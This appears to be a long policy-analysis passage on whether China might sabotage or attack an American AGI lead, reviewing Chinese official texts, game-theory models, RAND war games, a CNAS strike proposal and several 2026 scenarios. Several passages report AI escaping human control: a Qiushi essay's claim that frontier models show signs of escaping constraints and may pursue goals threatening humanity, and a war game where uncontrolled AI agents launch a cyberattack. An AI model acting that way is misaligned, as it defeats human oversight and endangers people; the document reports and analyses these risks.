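The United States can lower p and D by making its lead less frightening or more profitable for China. Joint research, technology exchanges and more openness could all help. Mueller thinks this approach is currently more promising with other countries than with China, because reputations change slowly and Beijing would give more weight to American actions than to words.

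The approaches can interfere with each other. Heavy protection makes data centers harder to attack, but might reassure China less than leaving them vulnerable. Sharing technology could reduce suspicion but also make China better at cyberattacks. Mueller therefore favors measures with few such side effects, including spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers.

Patell and Guest find that the United States could not reassure rivals simply by spending money to show good intentions. An aggressive American government would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one would, so it would willingly spend as much. A better method might be to place assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it violated another country's rights. But AGI could enlarge the economy so much that losing those assets would matter little.

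The strongest reassurance would be to build AI systems that could not, or would not, help trample anyone. China would have to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems. It would also need to know that the limits would carry over to every later system that American AI helped design. Nobody can yet guarantee any of this. Patell and Guest point out that even partial reassurance could be useful, since it only needs to keep Beijing below the point at which it would attack. In the earlier example, reducing p from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the highest risk of war that Beijing would accept from about 19% to 12.5%.

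Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could control the message, because AI companies have strong financial reasons to make large claims. Western scenarios in which the winner rules the world could also help create the Chinese fear they depend on, if Chinese officials take them seriously.

### Following instead of attacking

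All three approaches assume that China might want to attack. Mueller warns that its leaders might not, because they could prefer to follow close behind and apply American discoveries better than the Americans do. This would be a reasonable strategy if AGI spread slowly. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

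Other contributors also expect China to stay close. Brundage writes that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work, so other countries will not be far behind and will be limited mainly by computing power. In the chapter on arms control, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time.

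Following American research can be better for China than attacking, even if an attack carries no risk of war. Suppose following would reduce the chance of subjugation from 30% to 10%, but an attack would end China's access to that research. An attack with an even chance of success would leave a 15% chance of subjugation, compared with 10% if China kept following.

That result depends on China's continued access to American models. If American companies stopped the theft, or if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a stolen model was soon obsolete, following would become less attractive. Better security against spies could therefore make sabotage more tempting, although many of the same measures would make it harder.

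Some Chinese writing supports the idea that the country expects to win by using AI well. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a feature on what people need as AI becomes stronger in the Communist Party journal Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei writes that competition is moving from model size to practical applications. Yang thinks China's electricity supply, complete range of industries and data from its huge market give it an advantage there. But Yang also criticizes the country's habit of "follower-style innovation" and wants it to lead. So China may be following because it lacks the best chips, not because its leaders chose to let the Americans reach AGI first.

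### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Official Chinese texts now treat AGI and the dangers of AI much more seriously than before. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a call to "explore pathways toward" AGI. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the Chinese term for AGI could once simply mean general-purpose AI, but the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. Qian nevertheless calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is about to transform everything. The plan's summary does not mention AGI, and the government's AI targets for 2026 mostly concern practical uses.

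Many Chinese scientists also think AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take much longer than software that rewrites itself in a data center. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who emphasizes interaction with the physical world, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025. The briefing doesn't show whether its members accept that view, but if they do, they will expect a gradual shift in power and see less reason for a sudden attack.

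The Party voiced more worry about AI in public during 2026. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI brought a risk of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She cautions that it doesn't show China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concerns. Controllability has long meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology.

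The most alarming official text is Qing Yuan's essay on how to respond to the challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), in the November 16 issue of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors apparently wanted more people to see it.

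Qing fears AI itself rather than an American victory, and describes a danger that crosses borders and that no country can manage alone. Qing criticizes "individual countries", obviously meaning the United States, for export controls and for putting their own security above that of others, but the resulting harms are a wider gap between rich and poor countries and less trust between great powers. The proposed remedy is cooperation, beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing never suggests that an American lead would be fatal to China, and makes no threat of preventive action.

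Outsiders also disagree about how much authority the warning carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. After meeting Xi on November 19, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short published account of the meeting gives little more detail. Even a firm agreement would not show whether an American lead frightens Beijing.

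Chinese analysts have some concern about an American lead. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) discussed Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, and warned that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank in Beijing. Intensified competition is a much milder prospect than trampling.

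Others think the American technical lead keeps shrinking. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary on technological change and global governance, cites among other evidence the Chinese model Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Beijing now talks more about safety partly because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Leaders who think they are catching up have little reason to gamble on an attack. But public rankings leave out whatever American companies have not released, so suddenly discovering that the lead is larger than they thought could change these leaders' minds.

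The attitudes of Chinese companies are weaker evidence of what the Party thinks. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the country's AI community cares more about useful applications than about AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies believed in AGI but not in superintelligence. If officials believed the same, they might expect AGI to change the economy greatly but not to make the United States unbeatable.

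Qian warns against judging Chinese intentions by the words officials use. Chinese laboratories already use AI to write code and design new models, but rarely describe this as self-improvement or a path to AGI. Leaders could come to fear an American lead much more without using the terms that Western analysts look for. Delaney's 70% is a forecast of such a change, so today's mild language does not refute it.

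China's handling of its best models may be more informative. At the July conference, Xi reaffirmed support for open-source AI, which lets American companies study and use Chinese models. A government that expected the leading AI power to dominate the world would probably be more secretive, although sharing models also helps China win foreign users and weaken American companies. If Beijing stopped sharing them, that could be a sign of growing fear, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says it might also stop because advanced models are expensive to train and releasing them is becoming more dangerous.

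## Game models and simulations in which China's risk tolerance is a number

Outsiders can only infer how much China's leaders fear an American lead, but anyone who models the race as a game has to put a number on that fear. Such a game specifies the players, the moves each can make, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. China's payoffs then determine the highest risk of war it would accept.

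### Root's game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, each country chooses only once. They would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the game's equilibrium, in which neither country could do better by changing only its own move, is mutual sabotage.

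Root structured this game as a prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray each other. The table has the same structure, with invented payoffs and China's listed first in each pair.

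| | United States refrains | United States sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| China refrains | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| China sabotages | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the United States refrains, China gets a payoff of 12 from sabotage and 10 from restraint. If the United States sabotages, China gets 5 from sabotage and 2 from restraint. Sabotage is therefore China's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the United States does. The United States faces the same payoffs, so both countries end up with 5 instead of the 10 each would get if both refrained.

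This result depends entirely on how the players rank the outcomes. In any prisoner's dilemma, each player most prefers to sabotage a rival that holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual sabotage and, last, being the only one to hold back. Choosing this game therefore assumes that Beijing ranks the outcomes as Washington does, which is a form of mirror-imaging. If China were a fast follower that expected to copy an intact American project, it might value mutual restraint at 13 instead of 10. It would then have no reason to attack unless it expected the Americans to attack.

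A model's result also depends on which moves it includes. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. The lone builder then gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, so building them is a prisoner's dilemma. But the post treats using them as a separate game, the one behind mutual assured destruction. Similarly, a country could have strong reasons to build AGI but no reason to bomb its rival's data centers.

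### How much retaliation would make sabotage stop paying

The table leaves out retaliation. Suppose each country that commits sabotage must also expect a cost r from the other side's response. China's payoff from sabotage falls to 12 − r if the United States refrains, and to 5 − r if the United States also sabotages. The change has different effects depending on the size of r:

- Below 2, sabotage is still the best choice whatever the other country does.
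- Between 2 and 3, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are both equilibria.
- Above 3, each country does best by refraining, whatever the other does.

We can convert r into a risk of war by assuming that retaliation matters only if it leads to a major war, and that such a war would mean a loss of 40 for China on the table's scale. An expected loss of 2 then corresponds to a 5% chance of war, and a loss of 3 to 7.5%. China's risk tolerance is therefore 5% if it trusts the Americans to hold back and 7.5% if it expects them to sabotage Chinese projects.

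Root's later games add AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes competition more intense and the situation less stable. A final extension adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous technology. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. The next table uses invented numbers to show how most of these changes might affect China's risk tolerance.

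| Version of the game | Highest acceptable risk of war if China expects American restraint | If China expects American sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 5% | 7.5% |
| Wonder weapons: a lone saboteur gains 4 more and its victim loses 4 more | 15% | 17.5% |
| Pre-emptive strikes: the victim of one-sided sabotage loses 3 more | 5% | 15% |
| Shared catastrophe: both countries lose 3 unless both refrain | none | 7.5% |
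| Original payoffs, but war costs China 20 instead of 40 | 10% | 15% |

Wonder weapons triple the risk China would accept from a peaceful rival, even though its leaders fear war as much as before. The option of a pre-emptive strike doubles the acceptable risk if China does not trust Washington, but has no effect if it does. The prospect of a shared catastrophe removes any reason for China to attack while America is holding back. It does not restrain China once the Americans have started, because the catastrophe is then coming anyway.

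The results also depend heavily on the payoffs. A modeler who was unsure whether the gain from attacking a peaceful rival was 1 or 6, and whether the loss from a war was 20 or 80, could defend any risk tolerance from about 1% to 30%. At the low end, China would hardly risk a cyberattack that might be traced, while at the high end it could fire missiles if it thought the Americans would probably back down.

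### RAND's earlier model of acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the two countries a choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by spending less effort on reducing risks. Neither can attack the other. One country gets AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Both lose c if either accelerates.

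If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, China can expect a payoff of 60 when both countries stay cautious. If only China accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 50% to 70% and its expected payoff is 76 − c. China therefore gains from accelerating if c is below 16, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, China does better by staying cautious as long as the United States does. The general threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

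But if the United States accelerates, China gets 44 − c from caution and 60 − c from accelerating. The cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. China should accelerate even if c is 1,000, because American acceleration has already exposed everyone to the danger.

That result depends on the assumption that a second country in the race adds no further danger. If Chinese acceleration raised the cost by another 20, China would stay cautious even against a racing America, because it would gain only 16 by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes future models could explore.

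The paper assigns China and the United States the same rewards, costs and beliefs rather than estimating China's payoffs separately. It describes this symmetry as a limitation and mentions evidence that Washington may be more focused on building frontier models and Beijing on putting them to use.

The example can include that difference. If China were so good at using other countries' technology that B was worth 80 to it, it would gain only 4 by accelerating against a cautious America. With c at 10, it would prefer mutual caution. But the Americans, for whom B is still 20, would accelerate whatever China did, and China would then gain 4 by joining them. Better evidence about China would therefore change the example's explanation of why China accelerates, but not the prediction that both countries do. China would let the Americans race alone only if it preferred coming second, with B above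 100.

This model includes the risk of war in c, along with the risks of uncontrolled AI and new weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese government that feared war but not rogue AI could therefore have the same c as one with the opposite fears. This makes the model more useful for explaining why China might race than for predicting whether it would attack.

### Repeated games and the approach of AGI

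Root's finding that repetition makes matters worse is surprising, because game theorists usually expect it to help. If two countries meet repeatedly with no known end, each can punish a betrayal in a later round, so they can sustain cooperation if they are patient. Cooperation breaks down if they know which round will be the last. They would have no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

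AGI makes repeated play less helpful because its arrival ends the game, as Abraham and colleagues point out. In their repeated version, each round may produce AGI. If it does not, the countries receive smaller benefits from ordinary progress and choose again.

Suppose that a round lasts a year, and that a country whose rival is cautious gains 1 more each year by being cautious too, perhaps because it avoids damaging accidents. With c at 10 and the other figures as before, accelerating is worth an extra 6 if AGI arrives. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual caution can last only while the yearly chance of AGI is below about 14%. If China's leaders came to believe that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the year, they would do better to accelerate, even if nothing else had changed.

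The threat of punishment could extend cooperation, but only if each country could detect the other's cheating in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues analyze a variant in which a single betrayal leads both countries to accelerate permanently. This threat deters cheating most when AGI is far away, and much less when a country might win the race before its rival noticed.

### The Manhattan Trap and the price of trust

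*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, models a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country prefers to refrain if its rival refrains and to race if its rival races. In the paper's example, both countries receive 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both race. The text implies that a lone racer should receive 2 and its victim 0, but the printed table swaps those two numbers, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did.

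With the corrected payoffs, China would do better to refrain from racing even if it had little trust in the Americans. If it thought there was a 20% chance that they would refrain, its expected payoff would be 2 from refraining and 1.2 from racing. Refraining is the better choice whenever that chance is above one in nine, or about 11%.

Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis would hold even if countries only mildly preferred mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium, but it would require much more trust. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, China would have to think American restraint more likely than not. At 2.1, barely better than winning the race alone, China would have to be about 91% sure that America would hold back. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how bad a race would be for each country and how well each could verify the other's promises.

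They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That is doubtful if the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public.

*The Manhattan Trap* explains the danger of war in its text rather than in its payoff table. It argues that China might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity if it thought a limited attack, for example with conventional weapons or hackers, could destroy America's lead without starting a full-scale war.

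Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a significant risk of war in only three cases: China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, Washington hides how close it is, or China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. They find none of these very reassuring. If China were unaware, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy would probably fail, and a close race would leave no time for safety.

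Some of this rests on evidence about China. The paper cites research on Chinese strategists who want "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. An AI that could disable China's nuclear forces would end that mutual vulnerability, so the research helps explain what Beijing might fear, but not how much risk of war it would accept in response. Katzke and Futerman admit that Chinese policy is hard to predict. They also cite a war game in which the countries behind in an AI race regularly turned to direct military conflict.

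Their two basic assumptions are that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They don't defend them, because they want to show that the American argument for racing is self-defeating. Using these assumptions to criticize that argument is fair, but they are a poor basis for forecasting Chinese behavior.

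China's payoffs are also partly based on the American case. One danger that makes racing unattractive is that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow liberal democracy at home, but Katzke and Futerman analyze this danger only for the United States. China is not a liberal democracy, and its leaders might either fear a coup by whoever ran the Chinese project or welcome a tool that strengthened their control. If they expected it to strengthen their control, racing alone would be worth more to Beijing than the table shows.

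### When fear of catastrophe does not restrain a country

More recent models of the same two countries reach very different conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has each state choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and calculates how large the downsides of racing must be before pausing serves a state's own interests. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their article appeared less than six months after Root's model had produced mutual sabotage.

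*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, two rivals decide when to deploy AGI, and the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect their decision. Waiting does not make the world safer, because the other country may deploy a dangerous system anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace, so each side is less willing to strike first if war would be more destructive.

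The contrast holds only if the winner of the AGI race dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. Fearon's argument about submarines and hidden warheads gives reason to doubt that China could be dominated this way. If the Chinese deterrent survived, coming second would be tolerable, and there would be less reason to deploy a system that might destroy everyone.

This result also cannot simply be carried over from deploying AGI to attacking a rival. In the model, fear of catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy because a country cannot prevent the danger by waiting. A Chinese attack that destroyed the American project might prevent it, so a greater fear of runaway AI would make attacking more attractive. But the attack would also create a danger of war that China could have avoided by doing nothing. A Chinese government could therefore be willing to deploy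 a very dangerous AI system but unwilling to bomb a data center.

### Exercises in which China follows a script

Simulations with human players can capture confusion, haste and disagreement, which simple game models leave out. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations to prepare officials, executives and others for disruption by advanced AI. In the two published exercises from its "Day After AGI" series described here, the players advise the American president, and China's behavior is part of the scenario.

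Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, *Two Moonshots*, six times. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company says it has reached AGI first and asks the government for support. The designers wrote the Chinese program into the scenario, so it is not evidence that Beijing would start one. The scenario also does not cover what China would do on learning that it had lost.

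Participants in the exercise who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese program or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Americans with the same briefing divided in this way, and Chinese officials might divide along similar lines, so giving China a single payoff for an American lead is a considerable simplification. The outcome could depend on which officials were in the room. The American results cannot show how many Chinese officials would be on each side. Even an exercise with a full Chinese team would mainly record how its players imagined Beijing, unless they had unusual knowledge of the leadership.

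The other exercise, *Robot Insurgency*, is more informative about the retaliation China might face. It begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States from an unknown source. Ten to 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players learn only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four runs, participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

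That confusion could help a covert saboteur, but it also makes restraint less safe, because the Americans could blame China for an attack it had not ordered. Suppose Beijing saw a 5% chance of war from such a mistake if it did nothing, and a 12% chance of war if it carried out sabotage. Only the additional 7 percentage points would count against the sabotage. With the original payoffs in the reworked version of Root's game, China would still reject that added risk if it expected American restraint, but would accept it if it expected American sabotage.

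## Scenarios of 2026 in which Washington strikes, or no one does

Players in RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise had to advise the American president about a Chinese crash program to build AGI. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, takes up the same problem. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program. The report also covers economic growth and propaganda, among other subjects, but the press focused mainly on the option of American military strikes on Chinese data centers. Two other documents from 2026, Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 and the AI Futures Project's Plan A, describe the same rivalry with very different outcomes.

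### AGI without automatic dominance

Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and speculates about what the two governments would do, drawing on the history of their rivalry. He does not forecast whether or when AGI will arrive.

He considers four interpretations of China's AI policy and concludes that the truth may be a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never. Qian similarly describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced.

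Stokes thinks a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence before it could dominate the other, and AGI would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He considers five ways AGI could shift the balance of power and looks for the limits of each. The five are faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects of such changes.

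Like Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, this skepticism lowers p in the decision rule, but it does so for whichever country is behind. It therefore weakens the case for an American attack on a Chinese project as much as the case for a Chinese attack on an American one. Stokes can still reasonably want Washington to study strikes, since a small chance of an enormous loss deserves some planning, but it is harder to see how his general account of AGI would justify carrying them out.

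He divides the approach of AGI into four phases:

1. Both countries are trying to build it.
2. One country is about to succeed.
3. One country has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

These phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight. The trailing country might then believe it had a few months left to act when its rival already had a working system. It might also attack a rival that was still years away from AGI.

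### What the country behind might do

*Superpowers and AGI* describes how the "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltrating its facilities or hacking them. Stokes suggests that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, takes the laggard to be the United States, but the term fits whichever country is behind, so it describes China if the United States leads. Read this way, the passage supports the prediction that Beijing might attempt deniable sabotage because it expects to get away with it.

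If China gets AGI first, Stokes wants the United States to be ready to steal the technology or reverse engineer it. The South China Morning Post reported that he considers this legally and morally defensible because of China's own alleged thefts of American intellectual property. He also admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not organized themselves to collect technological secrets. *AI 2027* instead has China copying the United States.

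The United States leads by several months in frontier models, but Stokes thinks China might leap ahead, citing its progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. According to the South China Morning Post, he writes that Washington should consider extreme actions if China makes a surprise breakthrough, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. Some of these strikes could come before China had AGI, which would make them preventive in the strict sense. American agencies would have to choose the targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war.

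*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He also writes that bombing would cross a threshold that China and the United States have never crossed.

Stokes's formal advice is milder than the coverage implied. In the executive summary, he recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI, and does not mention strikes. A government could run the exercise and conclude that it should never strike. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report whose title means "crazy proposal", had a headline saying that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.

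### The intelligence a strike would need

At an online event on September 3, 2026, Stokes argued that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and based policy on the science.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that China is about to reach AGI. American intelligence would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance of a correct alarm would then be 4% and the chance of a false one 9.5%, so an alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that to about 81%.

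This changes how much risk of war Washington could accept. Suppose a genuine Chinese AGI would carry a 30% chance of American subjugation, a false alarm would carry none, and the other values match the earlier examples for China. The highest acceptable risk of war would then be about 15% after an alarm from the more reliable system and under 6% after one from the less reliable system. A missile attack on a nuclear-armed country would almost certainly exceed the lower limit.

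American agencies are also least likely to have good intelligence about a surprise breakthrough, because it would not be much of a surprise if they had been following the project closely. If the advance came from robotics, the most important sites might be laboratories and factories rather than the giant data centers that satellites can find. Stokes's summary recommends better ways to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would help more with noticing such a project than with locating its sites.

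### The reaction in Washington and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, told the South China Morning Post that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb them because of how China might or might not use them. Part of his objection applies to any preventive attack, since it punishes a country for something it has not done. Stokes had already conceded the danger of war, so the two disagree mainly about whether it is wise to plan for such an attack at all.

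Chinese commentators took up the word "reckless". It opens the title of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which the nationalist news site Guancha published on September 4. A version of the commentary on a Chinese-Canadian news site argues that competition in technology is no reason to go to war. It acknowledges that a think tank report is not American government policy, but says that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also repeats China's position that people must keep control of military AI.

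The next day, Kankan News, an outlet of Shanghai's state broadcaster, carried a response from Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute. The headline called the talk of attacking Chinese data centers a sign that the Americans were getting anxious. WinFuture reported that Chinese state media equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classified the proposal as a hazard that could plausibly lead to serious harm.

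The Guancha commentary contains no threat to attack American data centers in return. It also dismisses AGI as a technological hypothesis that has yet to materialize. It therefore presents the report as evidence of American hostility without endorsing the claim that AGI would decide the contest between the two countries. A government would probably need to believe both before it attacked an American project. Chinese officials who read the report the same way might trust Washington less without becoming much more afraid of American AI.

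Neither Guancha nor Peng speaks for the leadership, and public outrage is a poor guide to what military planners do. Those planners might respond by moving computing power underground, dispersing it or improving air defenses. These precautions would make American strikes less effective, but American analysts could mistake them for preparations for a conflict.

Stokes does not want Washington to rely on force, and his report also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its recent work, lists an article in which he and Daniel Remler urge Trump to talk to Xi about military AI. They think the two governments could agree on measures to prevent accidents without giving up much military innovation. Before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, Stokes said the best one could expect was for both sides to find the talks constructive.

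### Anthropic's American lead

The United States and China do not attack each other in either scenario of Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. In the first scenario, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. An American company makes a major advance that year, which China cannot match until 2029 or 2030.

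In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States, which shifts the balance of power toward China. Chinese military hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in America and most other countries, enough to disrupt essential services. This is the most threatening Chinese behavior in the paper.

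Anthropic's scenarios include no preventive Chinese response to the American lead. The closest they come to explaining why is one sentence in the first scenario, which calls America's overwhelming AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Anthropic also expects the advantage to give Washington leverage that would give Beijing more reason to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

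Deterrence of this kind might work once the lead exists, but it doesn't address what China does in the two years before, when it can see the lead coming. Mazarr's plan to protect data centers has the same weakness, since the pressure to attack is greatest before the protection is in place.

Anthropic's description of the lead makes this problem worse. Anthropic argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms, that frontier models will increasingly help build their successors, and that an army can field a new AI capability within weeks. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, the losing side has the strongest motive for a preventive attack when a shift in power is large, fast and lasting. Anthropic instead regards a close race as the destabilizing outcome, mainly because companies and governments would neglect safety to avoid falling behind.

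One possible answer is that Beijing might never face a last chance to act, since Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest. Another is that the first scenario begins with measures China has already tolerated for years. Successive American governments restricted chip exports without provoking an attack, and closing loopholes one at a time might not provoke one either. But the paper doesn't make this argument, and its talk of locking in a lead suggests the opposite.

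Anthropic does cite a sign of Chinese alarm. After it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the quote to show how quickly AI is advancing, and does not consider what a government that felt so far behind might do.

The omission partly reflects the paper's purpose. Anthropic wrote the scenarios to show American policymakers what would follow if they acted, or failed to act, on export controls and distillation, and it would benefit commercially from action on both. The two futures therefore differ in what Washington chooses, and China mostly adapts. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He directs the question at a later essay by Anthropic's chief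 executive, Dario Amodei, but it applies equally to the first scenario.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, offers several visions of how AGI might change the fortunes of states. These are useful for comparing outcomes, but a description of the world after one country has pulled ahead is weak evidence that its rival would let it do so. To support that claim, an author has to follow the rival's decisions through the months when it could still interfere.

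### An enforced tie

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 policy scenario, gives China a reason not to attack. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The story starts much like *AI 2027*, but the United States makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as they naturally would, and try to thwart the Americans whenever they have an incentive to.

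In the late 2020s, an American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. Its leaders share American worries that AI is advancing too fast, is disrupting society and could cause a catastrophe. They also know they are losing, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

China's motives in Plan A are much the same as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but this time the American president wants a deal. Plan A also describes in detail the kind of peaceful outcome that Alexander hoped for in his 2025 blog post.

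A good enough deal can be better for China than even a risk-free attack, and so can following American research. In the earlier example, an attack left a 15% chance of subjugation, so Beijing would do better to sign a deal that cut the chance to 5%.

The deal has to work without trust, because each government assumes the other will cheat. It has three main parts:

- China and the United States jointly control the supply of new AI chips.
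- They trace the existing chips, of which the AI Futures Project expects them to find about 98.5%.
- All these chips go to data centers that both countries' inspectors can monitor.

The project expects China to hide as many of the remaining chips as it can and use them for military AI. It calculates that this secret program would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

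These rules address the commitment problem directly, because the United States gives up its lead instead of promising not to abuse it. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. The plan also confines AI-driven economic growth to special zones that both sides monitor, because if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

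The deal could also weaken Beijing's AI motive for moving on Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the chips the deal covers, and Chinese inspectors would help check where they went. The deal would thus give Beijing some of the influence over the chip supply that other writers expect it to seek through a blockade.

Alexander's summary leaves a difficult period at the start, because the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. During an intelligence explosion, that might be long enough for the leader to become unbeatable. Until the technology was ready, China would need some other assurance, such as being able to confirm from electricity use that the largest American training runs had halted.

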